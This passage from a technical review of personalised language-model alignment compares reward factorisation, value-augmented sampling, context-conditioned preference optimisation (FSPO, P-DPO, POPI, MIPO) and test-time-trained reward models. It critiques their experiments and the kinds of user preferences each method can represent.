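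Only the product of β and λ_u affects the output, so the length of a user's weight vector λ_u also sets how strongly VAS steers. Under PReF, a user who has answered no questions has weights of zero and gets the base model's output. A user whose choices are inconsistent gets a short weight vector, so VAS steers only weakly. LoRe's weights always sum to one, so they carry less information about how firm a user's tastes are.

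The sum is valid only if all J value functions describe continuations by the same model. A second round of training on steered answers, which helped in Liu and colleagues' single-reward tests, would undermine this because steering for Ana produces different answers from steering for Ben, so values learned from her answers would be wrong for him.

### Why soft values don't add up

The exact steering rule uses soft values, (1/β) · log E[exp(β · r)], which are not linear in the reward, so adding the soft values of the base rewards can give the wrong total. Suppose β = 1, a user's weights are (1, 1), and a partial answer leads to base rewards of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The user's total reward is 1 either way, so its soft value is 1. Each base reward on its own is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its soft value is log((1 + e)/2) ≈ 0.62, and the two add up to 1.24. The expected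 values are 0.5 each and add up to the correct total of 1.

The sum is too high here because the two rewards offset each other, which neither soft value can reflect. If the outcomes were (1, 1) and (0, 0) instead, the separate soft values would still add up to 1.24, but the true soft value would be 1.43. For small β, it is approximately

λ_u · E[φ] + (β/2) · λ_uᵀ C λ_u

where C is the covariance matrix of the base rewards over the continuations. A weighted sum of soft values leaves out the covariances and multiplies each variance by λ_uj instead of its square. Negative weights make this worse. For a user with a weight of −1 on a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true soft value is −0.38. Reversing the sign of the reward's soft value gives −0.62, which is further off than the expected value of −0.5.

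The approximation suggests a compromise for gentle steering, in which a value network could predict both the J averages and C. For J = 6, this adds 21 numbers per partial answer. Exact steering at any strength would require the joint distribution of all J rewards. VAS's simpler rule is therefore a disadvantage when everyone shares one reward, but it makes personalisation much easier.

### Several rewards at once, and one reward in varying amounts

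Han and colleagues tested the combination on summaries, using their value functions for how well the source supports the summary, how well the summary covers the main ideas and how concise it is. They had trained the three separately and combined them, with equal weights, only when generating text. They compared this with PPO trained on all three rewards together and with Rewarded Soup, which trains a separate language model with PPO for each reward and then averages the models' parameters.

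VAS outperformed both and raised all three rewards. The jointly trained PPO model kept switching between rewards during training. It balanced them reasonably well partway through, but had collapsed on one by the end. PPO's instability, which Han and colleagues had also seen elsewhere, therefore explains part of VAS's advantage. They tried only equal weights, so the test shows that separately trained value functions can work together, but not that changing the weights gives different users what they want.

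Another experiment kept a single reward and varied β. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to follow instructions, then asked it for one-paragraph explanations of topics such as data compression. They trained one value network on answer length and another on the scores of a small formality classifier, using 15,000 topics. With the length network, the average word count fell steadily as β rose. A user could set the length of answers by changing β, whereas PPO would need a new training run for each setting.

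For formality, Han and colleagues give examples but no measurements. The formal explanations read like encyclopedia entries, and the casual ones include jokes and slang. Some of the casual ones also lose their content. An explanation of peripheral vascular disease is just one question about blood not reaching the arms and legs, and one of the mortgage interest deduction begins by recommending a refinance. Changing β clearly changes the style, but a user who changes it too much may get a worse explanation.

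### PReF with value-augmented sampling

Shenfeld and colleagues combined the two methods in their experiments on PRISM. They used PReF to learn each simulated user's weights and VAS to steer the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. A language model then compared the steered answers with unsteered ones. The steered answers had a win rate of 76.7% after the user had made five choices and 80.2% after ten.

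They also tested a much simpler way to personalise, using the system prompts that PRISM's participants had each written. A system prompt is a standing instruction telling a language model how to behave. One prompt asked for a loyal, honest friend who gives concise answers and admits to having no feedback to offer. Answers generated with these prompts had a win rate of 61.9%.

The gap is large, but the two methods used different information. The profile GPT-4o used to simulate each participant included the system prompt and the person's values, age, job and ratings of qualities such as factuality. PReF learned from choices based on the whole profile, while the prompted model received only one item from it. A fairer test would give the prompted model the full profile, or the same five or ten choices.

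Much of PReF's advantage may also come from preferences that users share. Shenfeld and colleagues also optimised answers for a single reward trained on everyone's choices, and they report that PReF improved on this by around 10% on PRISM. If they mean percentage points, answers optimised for the shared reward won roughly 67% to 70% of comparisons with unsteered answers, more than the personal prompts did. Most of PReF's gain over a 50% win rate would then come from learning what GPT-4o's simulated participants liked in general.

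No real participant judged any of these answers. Bose and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid because people in an existing dataset aren't available to rate newly generated text. They add that the language models used as judges tend to favour majority tastes, which is a particular problem when the aim is to serve people who differ from the majority.

Shenfeld and colleagues also leave out how they built the value functions. They note that the weighted sum lets a developer use existing steering methods, which suggests that they trained J value functions once, but they don't confirm that all users shared them. They publish settings for the reward models but not the size of the value networks, the number of sampled answers, β, or the number of tokens evaluated at each step. Their results show that PReF and VAS can work together, but someone trying to reproduce the results would have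 to guess at much of the set-up.

On Attributes, Shenfeld and colleagues used best-of-N with a GPT-4 model instead of VAS, and they didn't use VAS in their study with volunteers either. The evidence for the full combination therefore comes from one dataset with simulated users.

Shenfeld and colleagues also propose using steering to write the questions that PReF asks. For a score difference of a given size, the most informative pair of answers differs along ν, the direction in which the user's weights are least certain. The model would therefore generate one answer with scores near ½ν and another with scores near −½ν. With VAS, a developer could approximate this by using ν and then −ν as the user weights, but VAS only pushes scores in a direction, so it wouldn't hit those targets exactly. If PReF had a good estimate of a user's taste for detail but not for formality, the model would write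 one formal and one informal answer to the same prompt.

### Reranking finished answers

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a factorised reward. The base functions score each of N answers once, giving N lists of J numbers, and ranking the answers for any user then takes only a few multiplications. The method needs no value functions and doesn't rely on approximations about unfinished text, but it can only choose from answers the base model writes.

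*Rethinking Personalized Generation* used PReF and LoRe to choose among 64 candidate explanations of why a product or place would suit a particular user. The chosen explanations were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with an explanation based on the user's own review. Each method fitted a user's weights to comparisons built from up to eight earlier reviews. On Amazon products, PReF's choices scored 0.260 and LoRe's 0.250, compared with 0.203 for a general-purpose language model, which chose little better than chance. On Yelp and Google reviews, the gains were between 0.011 and 0.017.

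The researchers then gave each user another user's fitted weights, a control missing from PReF's study with volunteers. The swap changed the average score by at most 0.0008. The selectors had learned what made a good explanation, but the personal weights contributed almost nothing. One reason is that the base model had read a summary of the user before writing the 64 candidates, so much of the personalisation had already happened. The result may not carry over to candidates written without a profile, but it shows that a personal reward can improve answers even when its personal part has almost no effect.

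### Merging models trained separately

Another approach is to train one language model for each base reward function and merge the J models to suit the user. Bose and colleagues recommend this for LoRe, but their experiments measure only how well LoRe predicts choices, not the text it would produce. Merging suits LoRe because its weights are non-negative. A negative weight, which PReF allows, would require the merged model to move away from one of its component models, whereas VAS can subtract the corresponding value.

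Rewarded Soup merges the parameters, so generating text costs no more than running one model. A method called MOD keeps the models separate and combines their token probabilities at every step:

π_u(a | s) ∝ π₁(a | s)^λ_u1 · π₂(a | s)^λ_u2 · … · π_J(a | s)^λ_uJ

If each π_j were the exact RLHF solution for φ_j, its log-probability for a token would equal the base model's log-probability plus β times the soft value, apart from a constant. With weights that sum to one, MOD's formula would therefore steer by a weighted sum of soft values, which has the error described above. Combining the probabilities of whole answers in this way would be exact, but a model that writes one token at a time can't do this directly.

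### Decoding methods built for personalisation

*PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also adjusts a frozen model's token probabilities with a weighted sum, but gets the weights from a written description such as "expert and comprehensive". It starts from successor features, the reinforcement learning term for the expected totals of φ under a fixed model. These are the same kind of average as V₁ to V_J and are linear for the same reason. PAD then applies the formula to the optimal steered model, which changes with the user's weights, so the sum is no longer exact. Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss for a new preference, but it grows with the length of the answer and the distance to the nearest preference already solved, so it is weak for long answers or unusual tastes.

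Chen and colleagues train PAD in two stages. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 first learns general token scores from preference pairs, with the preference weights held fixed. They then freeze the model and train an extra layer that turns the description of the user's preferences into weights. When the base model writes, PAD scores its ten most likely next tokens and picks the one with the best combination of score and probability. The training prompts also contain the description, so the weights may not account for all of the personalisation.

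The table compares methods that aimed to make answers helpful, harmless and humorous at once. The win rates show how often GPT-4 judged a method's answer better than the unsteered model's, and the rewards are averages over three reward models, one for each quality. The unsteered model's average reward was 0.32 on P-Soups and 0.17 on HelpSteer2, the two sets of test prompts.

| Method | Win rate, P-Soups | Win rate, HelpSteer2 | Reward, P-Soups | Reward, HelpSteer2 |
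|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | 76% | 60% | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| PPO on the combined reward | 33% | 58% | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Rewarded Soup | 59% | 51% | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Personalized Soups (also merges parameters) | 81% | 68% | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| MOD | 74% | 59% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| PAD | 78% | 69% | 0.85 | 0.70 |

PAD had the highest rewards, but in GPT-4's judgements it was about level with Personalized Soups, and on P-Soups it was only two points ahead of putting the description in the prompt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reward scores and GPT-4's judgements sometimes differ. PAD did better when it targeted one quality at a time, with win rates of 84% and 80%. As in Han and colleagues' formality examples, strong steering had a drawback. Raising β beyond a certain point lowered the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

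Chen and colleagues also used PAD's scores to choose the best of ten complete answers. This best-of-ten method did slightly better than token-by-token steering on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness. On humour, the unsteered model scored −0.92, best-of-ten −0.78 and steering 0.82. The base model rarely wrote anything funny, so best-of-ten had few funny answers to choose from. Best-of-ten also took about five times as long as steering. For users who want answers unlike those the base model usually writes, steering can produce answers that a small sample is unlikely to include.

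*T-POP* (2025) learns from a user's choices during use instead of from a description and, like PReF, treats the choice of comparisons as a bandit problem. Rewards rose sharply over the first 20 interactions and then levelled off. Its average reward was 14.7% higher than that of AMULET, another method that adapts a model at test time, but nearly all of this gain came from Qwen2-7B, where the reward was 28.0% higher. With Llama 3.1, the scores were almost equal, at 0.535 and 0.5325. These results are based on reward model scores, so they don't show whether people would notice the difference.

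Steering can be combined with prompting. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) represents users by how they rank broad values, and first selects the values relevant to the current question. A prompt naming only those values worked better than one containing the whole profile. Adding activation steering, which shifts the model's internal representations, or DPO training worked better still. Shenfeld and colleagues compared personal prompts with VAS but didn't combine them, although VAS can steer a prompted model.

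## Context-conditioned preference optimisation

Context-conditioned preference optimisation trains the language model on preference pairs, each with information about the person who made the choice. This context can be a record of earlier choices, a written summary, the name of a group or a learned code. After training, the model personalises its answers by taking the user's context as input along with the prompt. VAS instead leaves the model frozen and incorporates the user's preferences through value functions.

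### The loss and the reward it implies

Let c stand for whatever the model reads about the user. For a pair in which this user chose y over y′, the DPO loss becomes

−log σ(τ · log[π(y | x, c) / π₀(y | x, c)] − τ · log[π(y′ | x, c) / π₀(y′ | x, c)])

This is the ordinary DPO loss with c added to the prompt, and it implies a personal reward in the same way:

r(x, y, c) = τ · log(π(y | x, c) / π₀(y | x, c)) + a term that depends only on x and c

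The last term cancels in comparisons, as it does in ordinary DPO.

All users share one set of model weights. The context c changes what the network computes but not the weights, so a new user needs no training. Suppose Ana chose a detailed answer over a brief one, and Ben chose the brief one from the same pair. A model that can't tell them apart has an average loss of at least 0.69 on these two choices, which is the loss from giving each answer a probability of one half. A model that reads c can bring both losses close to zero. Training on disagreements like this one therefore teaches the model to use the context. Where all users agree, the model can lower the loss just as well by ignoring c.

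Some methods leave c out of the reference model and divide by π₀(y | x). Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the base model gives the detailed one a probability of 0.5 without Ana's context and 0.6 with it. The trained model, given the same context, raises this to 0.8. With τ = 1, the implied probability that Ana prefers the detailed answer is 0.73 if the reference model is given her context and 0.80 if it isn't. The 0.73 reflects only the change from training, while the 0.80 also includes the base model's shift from 0.5 to 0.6 when given the context.

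The Preference Pretrained Transformer was an early form of the idea. It was a single model trained offline with a loss that depended on a user's history, and it adapted to new feedback by reading it. It was tested on a contextual bandit problem, in which a model repeatedly picks an option and receives feedback, not on conversation.

### FSPO: learning to read a few choices

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) use a user's earlier choices as the context. At each training step, they pick a user and draw a few of that user's choices at random, usually four or eight. The prompt lists these choices, each with its question, both answers and a label for the preferred one. They compute the loss on a different choice by the same user and update the model. They draw a new set of choices each time a user comes up again, so the model trains on many different samples of one person's tastes.

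FSPO is meta-learning, like Cai and colleagues' meta reward modelling, because it trains a model to adapt to many users. FSPO adapts by taking the user's choices as context, whereas meta reward modelling takes a gradient step on the user's weights.

FSPO works with the DPO loss, but Singh and colleagues mostly used a variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO):

(h − 1/(2τ))², where h = log[π(y | x, c) / π₀(y | x, c)] − log[π(y′ | x, c) / π₀(y′ | x, c)]

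For a user who always makes the same choice, DPO keeps lowering the loss by pushing h towards infinity, whereas IPO gives h a fixed target. With the recommended setting of τ = 0.005, the target is 100, but this is a total over all the tokens of both answers. The two losses gave similar win rates in the main test, 82.6% for IPO and 81.3% for DPO.

A list of N yes-or-no choices contains at most N bits, so eight choices between fixed pairs can distinguish no more than 256 kinds of user. To make better use of these choices, Singh and colleagues add a step in which the model writes a description of the user before answering, then uses both the choices and the description to answer. They train this step on pairs of descriptions, preferring the one closer in meaning to the simulated user's true description.

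In one example, the true user is a 53-year-old travel blogger in North America who cares about mindfulness, long-term savings and meeting people. The model described her, based on her choices, as a thoughtful nature lover who values personal growth and human connection over technology. This description captures part of her outlook but misses her age, blog and finances.

### Making users who disagree consistently

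Singh and colleagues generated more than a million simulated preferences in three areas: reviews of films and books, explanations for readers with different levels of education, and everyday questions from people with varied lives. The last set, Roleplay, has 1,500 simulated users. For each user, a language model expanded a combination of age, gender and location into a short biography.

The answers had to differ enough for the users to disagree about them. Repeated samples from one model were nearly the same, with an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. Singh and colleagues therefore had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write an answer from each one. For a question about learning to cook, one viewpoint might favour online videos and another a cooking class. This lowered the similarity to 0.78, and using several models lowered it to 0.71.

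The users also had to be consistent. If a biography says nothing about food, a language model labelling pairs for that user might pick the vegan recipe once and the steakhouse the next time. When a biography didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a sentence to the biography that would lead to the same choice in future. This cut the average uncertainty of the labels from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. A label with an uncertainty of 0.64 nats comes out the same way 66% of the time, and one with 0.13 nats does so 97% of the time. Singh and colleagues also labelled each pair in both orders, dropped pairs where the order changed the result, and regenerated data when users disagreed too much with one another.

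These steps make the preferences easier to learn, but they also make the simulated users more consistent than most people. One clear benefit of the random additions is that a user's tastes don't simply follow from stereotypes about age, gender and location.

### Results with simulated users

The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each method's answers on Roleplay to those of the unmodified 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. GPT-4o read the simulated user's biography before judging. The users and questions were new to the trained models.

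| Method | Information about the user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | None | 72.4% |
| Unmodified model | Earlier choices | 63.2% |
| Supervised training on preferred answers | Earlier choices | 62.8% |
| VPL | Earlier choices | 67.3% |
| FSPO | Earlier choices | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a predicted description | Earlier choices | 90.3% |
| Unmodified model | True biography | 90.9% |

Training on everyone's preferences without user information raised the win rate to 72.4%, so more than two thirds of FSPO's gain over 50% could come from qualities that all the simulated users like. Including the user's earlier choices in the prompt added about ten points. FSPO's win rate was 65.7% with one choice, 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four, so it needed more than four to beat the version without user information.

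FSPO with a predicted description nearly matched the unmodified model with the true biography, but part of that success may come from how GPT-4o judges answers. The final answer to the travel blogger, for example, begins by telling her that it suits her love of human connection, personal growth and the environment. When GPT-4o judges how well an answer fits a biography, it may favour answers that mention such things, whether or not a person would.

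FSPO also did well on the explanations. In the harder version, with 550 simulated users whose knowledge varied by subject, it won 91.8% of comparisons with the unmodified model. Putting the choices in the unmodified model's prompt won 81.4%.

### The test with people

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people, with equal numbers from each gender and continent, through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person chose between answers to nine questions, and the model used those choices to personalise its answers to eleven more. For each of the eleven, the participant saw one FSPO answer and one baseline answer, in random order. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers matched the answers for length, layout and number of viewpoints.

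Although FSPO was trained entirely on simulated users, people preferred its answers in 68.2% of comparisons with the unmodified model and 72.3% of comparisons with a model trained to imitate the varied answers in the dataset. The reported margin of 1.9 points on the first figure is about one standard error for 550 independent comparisons, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 72%. The true interval is probably wider, because each participant supplied several comparisons and people differ in how much they like personalised answers.

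It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from personalisation. Neither baseline had gone through preference training on the Roleplay data, and in the simulation, a model given IPO training on that data without any user information won 72.4% of comparisons with the unmodified model. Singh and colleagues didn't show participants answers from this IPO model. Like PReF's study, theirs also didn't test answers based on someone else's choices.

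FSPO can also predict choices, since its loss implies a reward. On PRISM, Singh and colleagues report an accuracy of 82.8% for new users, compared with 61.7% for IPO without user information. FSPO's accuracy is far above the 60% to 65% that other personalised methods reached on PRISM, but they describe the experiment only briefly and don't say how they divided the data. If the choices in the prompt came from the same conversation as the test pair, they could include some of the same answers, which would make the prediction much easier.

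### Other kinds of context

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* introduces P-DPO, which learns ten vectors for each training user, each the size of a token embedding, and places them before the prompt. Half of the loss uses these personal vectors and the other half uses a generic set, which the model later uses for people it has no data on. One version builds each user's vectors as a weighted sum of shared vectors. This resembles reward factorisation, but the sum is an input to the network, so the resulting reward need not be linear in the weights.

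In one test, seven simulated users always preferred the longer of two summaries and three always preferred the shorter. After training, the P-DPO model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. If a user always picks the shorter text, the implied reward for brevity has no limit, so an empty summary is the best answer under that reward. The result shows that a learned code can reverse a model's behaviour, but also that training on perfectly consistent simulated users can produce useless answers.

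On PRISM, P-DPO won up to 66% of comparisons against a DPO model given the same written profiles, with GPT-4o as the judge. The test had only 76 comparisons and counted ties as wins for both sides. Half of the 20 participants were new to P-DPO and had only the generic code, so a personal code can't explain any gains for them.

*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to write a summary of a user's choices and another to read the summary and answer. It uses the version of the loss whose reference model doesn't see the summary. To train the summarising model, Chen and colleagues sample several summaries for the same user and reinforce those that most help a frozen answering model tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones. They can then train the answering model on the same loss.

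On the Roleplay data, POPI's answers won 70.1% of comparisons with the unmodified model, while those of a model trained to read the choices themselves, as FSPO does, won 38.7%. POPI's summaries averaged 200 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the choices they replaced. But summaries lose information, and on AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions, a model trained on the original user information predicted choices more accurately than POPI on all four test sets, by two to four points.

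The 38.7% is hard to reconcile with the 82.6% that Singh and colleagues reported for FSPO. Chen and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples, many fewer than Singh and colleagues, but FSPO still reached 70.1% when its developers used a tenth of their data for each user. Even without training, giving the model a user's choices produced a win rate of 63.2% in one study and 35.3% in the other, although both used the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with GPT-4o as the judge. Details such as the wording of the prompt or the treatment of long answers must therefore explain much of the gap, and neither win rate is very informative outside its own study.

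The summaries can also guide models that POPI didn't train. On the explanation task, eight other models had an average win rate of 70.8% with the summaries, compared with 63.1% with the original choices. But Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better with the original choices, at 72.4% against 70.2%.

ComPO (2024) uses the name of a Reddit community as the context, so it learns what groups prefer and needs no record of any individual. Adding the name during preference training improved the model considerably. Substituting the name of a random community made it worse, which shows that the model was using the name.

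**A contrast between answers.** Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing mutual information between user-contexts and responses improves LLM personalization*, do without preference labels on answers. Their method, MIPO, generates one answer with the user's context in the prompt and another without it, or with someone else's context. It treats the first as chosen and the second as rejected, then applies DPO. When the rejected answer comes from a prompt without context, the training pairs imply the reward

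r(x, y, c) = log(π₀(y | x, c) / π₀(y | x))

Suppose someone with a doctorate in mathematics asks what a random variable is. If the base model gives a formal definition with probability 0.4 when the context mentions the doctorate and 0.1 when it doesn't, the definition has a reward of log 4, or 1.39. A general explanation with probability 0.3 in both cases has a reward of zero. MIPO therefore strengthens whatever the base model already does in response to the context, and can't correct a wrong assumption about what such a user wants.

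For tests on Community Alignment and PRISM, Nam and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each person's preferences from their choices and used the description as context. A larger language model then scored how well answers met the described preferences. On Community Alignment, with the description in the prompt, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2's answers beat the person's original choice in 78.0% of comparisons before MIPO training and 93.7% after. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 rose only 3 points, from 78.5% to 81.5%, and gained half a point on PRISM. Larger models may already make good use of a description in the prompt, leaving less for MIPO to add. The scores also measure the description's influence on the answer, which is what MIPO strengthens, so they don't show that the people themselves would have preferred the new answers.

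### Reward models that read a user's choices

An in-context reward model also takes a user's earlier choices as input, but it only scores answers, so another method, such as best-of-N, has to use the scores to produce text. The difference matters because the strongest evidence that a model can misinterpret a user's history comes from reward models rather than models trained to write answers.

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reward models take account of which answer the user chose. They trained models with half a billion and one billion parameters on UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM, with four earlier choices in each prompt. They then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" on some or all of those choices without changing the answers. They kept only the swaps after which every simulated user consistent with the new history would prefer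 the other test answer, so a model that used the history correctly should change its prediction every time.

Among predictions that were correct before the swap, only 14% changed. Wang and colleagues also told the half-billion-parameter model explicitly that the labels, not the order of the answers, showed what the user liked. The share of changed predictions then rose from 7% to 9% on UF-P-2 but fell from 21% to 8% on UF-P-4.

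The models did use the history, which raised their accuracy on the UF-P-2 training pairs from 48% to 97% for the smaller model and from 50% to almost 100% for the larger one. Accuracy on new pairs, however, was only 53% and 52%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the history. This could happen if the combination of questions identifies a training example, because a model can then memorise the right answer without learning anything about the user.

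On UF-P-2, the swap test partly repeats the accuracy result. The dataset's two simulated users disagree about every pair, so an accuracy of 53% already implies that the model seldom adjusts its predictions correctly to the user. The swap test adds more on the other datasets, where a model can be right fairly often without knowing who the user is.

### Writing the choices into the weights

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to use the labels to change the model, so that it no longer has to interpret them as text. Their method, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), gives each user a modified copy of one weight matrix, W, in every sixth layer of the reward model. For each earlier choice, the model reads both answers, and the layer produces a list of numbers at the end of each, k⁺ for the chosen answer and k⁻ for the rejected one. P-TTT then updates the matrix:

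W ← W + η · v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here η is the step size, and v is a vector derived from the weights that turn the model's final representation into a score. The formula gives the update directly, so P-TTT needs no backward pass through the network. The rest of the model learns to use these updates beforehand, through ordinary training on many users.

In the simplified case of a single layer that feeds directly into the final score, the update changes the reward of a new answer with numbers k by

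η · (v_r · v) · Σ (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻) · k

where v_r contains the final scoring weights. The reward rises if the new answer resembles the answers that the user chose, and falls if it resembles those the user rejected. This is a weighted sum, as in reward factorisation, with the layer's numbers k as the base functions. The personal part of the user's weights is proportional to the sum of the differences between chosen and rejected answers. It also resembles the gradient step in meta reward modelling, except that surprising choices count no more than expected ones.

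Swapping all the labels exactly reverses the sign of this change, but it doesn't always reverse the prediction, because the shared part of the reward stays the same. If the shared model favours y by 0.3 and the user's choices add 0.5, swapping the labels turns a lead of 0.8 into a deficit of 0.2, and the prediction changes. If the shared model favours y by 0.6 instead, y still leads by 0.1 after the swap.

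With P-TTT, 78% of the initially correct predictions changed after the swap. Since the update rule almost guarantees a strong response to the labels, accuracy on new pairs is the better test. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with Qwen 2.5 (0.5B parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1B) as the reward models.

| Method | UF-P-2, Qwen | UF-P-4, Qwen | PersonalLLM, Qwen | UF-P-2, Llama | UF-P-4, Llama | PersonalLLM, Llama |
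|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% | 50.2% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Meta reward modelling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

The two methods that adjust weights to the user's choices did best in every column except UF-P-4 with Qwen, where meta reward modelling fell slightly behind the model that read the choices in its prompt. VPL's encoder did not improve on the shared reward in most columns. These results come from simulated users with clear-cut tastes. The PersonalLLM figures can't be compared with those from Lee and colleagues' test, in which a single shared reward reached about 90%.

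Wang and colleagues also replaced P-TTT's update with one designed for next-token prediction, like those in earlier test-time training methods. Accuracy with Qwen on UF-P-2 dropped from 75.4% to 50.1%, so changing weights at test time helps only if the update uses the labels. Removing the choices from the prompt after P-TTT's updates has almost no effect on accuracy.

### Do models trained to write answers have the same weakness?

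The swap test doesn't show that FSPO or other trained generators ignore the labels. FSPO uses a larger model, many more simulated users than the 2 to 100 in Wang and colleagues' training data, and a new sample of each user's choices every time that user appears in training. Resampling makes it harder for the model to memorise which history goes with which answer.

FSPO, though, could also have personalised some answers by using the questions in a user's history to guess who was asking, without learning much from the user's choices. Some of the Roleplay questions apply only to people with a particular trait, such as older people asking about retirement or women asking about breast cancer screening, so a history that contains one reveals something about the user whichever answer they chose. In the study with people, Singh and colleagues also used the participants' age group, gender and continent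 to choose the questions.

*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* is the closest test of generators. It gives language models the same request with different feedback histories, and any of the candidate answers could be the best, depending on the user's preferences. Models without special training struggled to use the feedback, both to score answers and to write them. Fine-tuning improved models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers call it "almost necessary". This suggests that preference training can teach a generator to use a history, but histories can differ in more than their labels.

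Tests with empty summaries in P-DPO and random community names in ComPO show that trained generators can depend strongly on their context, but neither method takes labelled choices as input. Nobody seems to have published a test that swaps the labels in FSPO's prompt and checks whether its ranking of two answers changes. This test would be easy to run because FSPO's loss already implies a reward for any answer. Repeating the human study with added answers generated from swapped labels would show whether the labels also affect which answers people prefer.

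## Which preferences each method can represent

The design of Wang and colleagues' reward models allowed them to respond to swapped labels in a user's history, but they seldom did. A method can therefore fail a user either because its formula can't express the user's taste, or because training doesn't produce a model that expresses it even though the formula could.

### Opposed tastes

With one base function (J = 1), user u's reward is λ_u φ₁(x, y). Two users can disagree about which answer is better only if their weights have opposite signs, so Ben can reverse Ana's ranking only if the method allows negative weights. LoRe's weights are non-negative and sum to one, so with J = 1 every user's weight is 1 and all users have the same reward.

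Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated users with likes and dislikes across ten concepts. All the users judged answers from the same pool, and for 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two users preferred different answers. With one base function (J = 1), LoRe reached an accuracy of 0.51, while a version with signed weights reached 0.89. With two base functions, LoRe also reached 0.89.

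Two functions are enough because LoRe can learn some function v and its opposite, −v. A user with weights a and 1 − a then has the reward

a · v + (1 − a) · (−v) = (2a − 1) · v

As a goes from 0 to 1, the multiplier goes from −1 to 1, so the user can like or dislike what v measures. The sum-to-one rule limits how strong this preference can be, but training can make v larger.

In general, requiring non-negative weights means adding only one base function, not doubling the number. Ben's weights on detail and formality are (−1, 1). With a third function, φ₃ = −(φ₁ + φ₂), his reward becomes 2φ₂ + φ₃, which has no negative weights. Dividing the weights by three makes them sum to one, and tripling the base functions restores the reward's strength. The restriction is therefore severe at J = 1 and minor at J = 8, both for LoRe and for Lee and colleagues' VRF.

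At J = 1, the single signed function allows only two rankings, one the reverse of the other. These predicted 89% of the choices, so the 60 simulated users must have fallen largely into two groups with opposite preferences, despite their ten concepts. The experiment cleanly isolates the effect of the sign, but it doesn't test whether a model can capture 60 different tastes.

Context-conditioned models have no weights to restrict, and P-DPO's long and empty summaries showed that a learned user code can reverse a model's behaviour.

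### A preferred middle

Suppose Ana likes answers of about 150 words. A base function for length L can't express this alone, because a positive weight makes the longest answer best and a negative weight makes the shortest best. A second base function for L² solves the problem:

−(L − c)² = 2c · L − L² − c²

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels when answers are compared. With L in hundreds of words, Ana's ideal length of 150 words is c = 1.5, which gives her weights of 3 on L and −1 on L². Answers of 50, 150 and 300 words then score 1.25, 2.25 and 0. Someone who prefers 50 words has weights of 1 on L and −1 on L², and the same answers score 0.25, −0.75 and −6.

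The same algebra covers PAL's ideal points. If f(x, y) is an answer's position in d dimensions and a_u is the user's ideal point, then

−‖f(x, y) − a_u‖² = 2a_u · f(x, y) − ‖f(x, y)‖² − ‖a_u‖²

The ideal-point reward is a factorised reward with d + 1 base functions. These are the d coordinates of f, with weights 2a_u, and the squared length of f, with a weight of −1 for every user. If that last weight can vary between users, the reward can also represent tastes that a fixed ideal point can't. A user with a weight of zero always wants more of some quality, and one with a positive weight dislikes intermediate values.

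In a second version of PAL, Chen and colleagues let the ideal point change with the prompt and score an answer by a dot product instead of a distance. Bose and colleagues show that this version is also a special case of the factorised reward. PReF's large lead over PAL on Attributes therefore can't come from PReF's formula allowing a different kind of preference. The number of functions, the restrictions on the weights and the training procedure are more likely reasons.

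PReF and LoRe can represent a preference for a middle amount of a quality, but they may not learn to. The simulated users in Attributes, and those in the main experiments of Barreto and colleagues, always want either more of a quality or less of it. Learning squared scores would do little to help a network predict such choices.

The penalty for moving away from the base model partly makes up for the lack of a squared term in the reward. If the base model's answer lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, then under the exact RLHF solution a reward linear in the length L shifts the curve without narrowing it. The right negative weight centres the answers on a target of 150 words, but 32% still miss it by more than 50 words. With τ = 1, the reward −0.0006 · (L − 150)² gives a mean of about 162 words and a standard deviation of 25, and only 7% of answers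 miss the target by more than 50 words.

### Tastes that depend on the prompt

Ana may want formal answers at work and casual ones at home. If a base function scores only the answer's formality, she has one weight for both situations. Her choices at work raise it and her choices at home lower it, so the fitted weight ends up near zero, as if she had no preference about formality.

The factorised formula can represent Ana's taste, because φ depends on the prompt as well as the answer. One base function could equal formality for work prompts and zero for all others, and a second could do the same for prompts from home. Ana's weights would then be 1 and −1. But personal weights can't create this distinction if the base functions lack it, and training produces it only if the training users differ in how their preferred tone changes between work and home. If they all want formal answers at work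 and casual ones at home, one function for appropriate tone is enough. If each wants the same tone everywhere, training can't learn two separate functions from their choices. The number of functions can grow quickly, since ten qualities in five situations could require 50.

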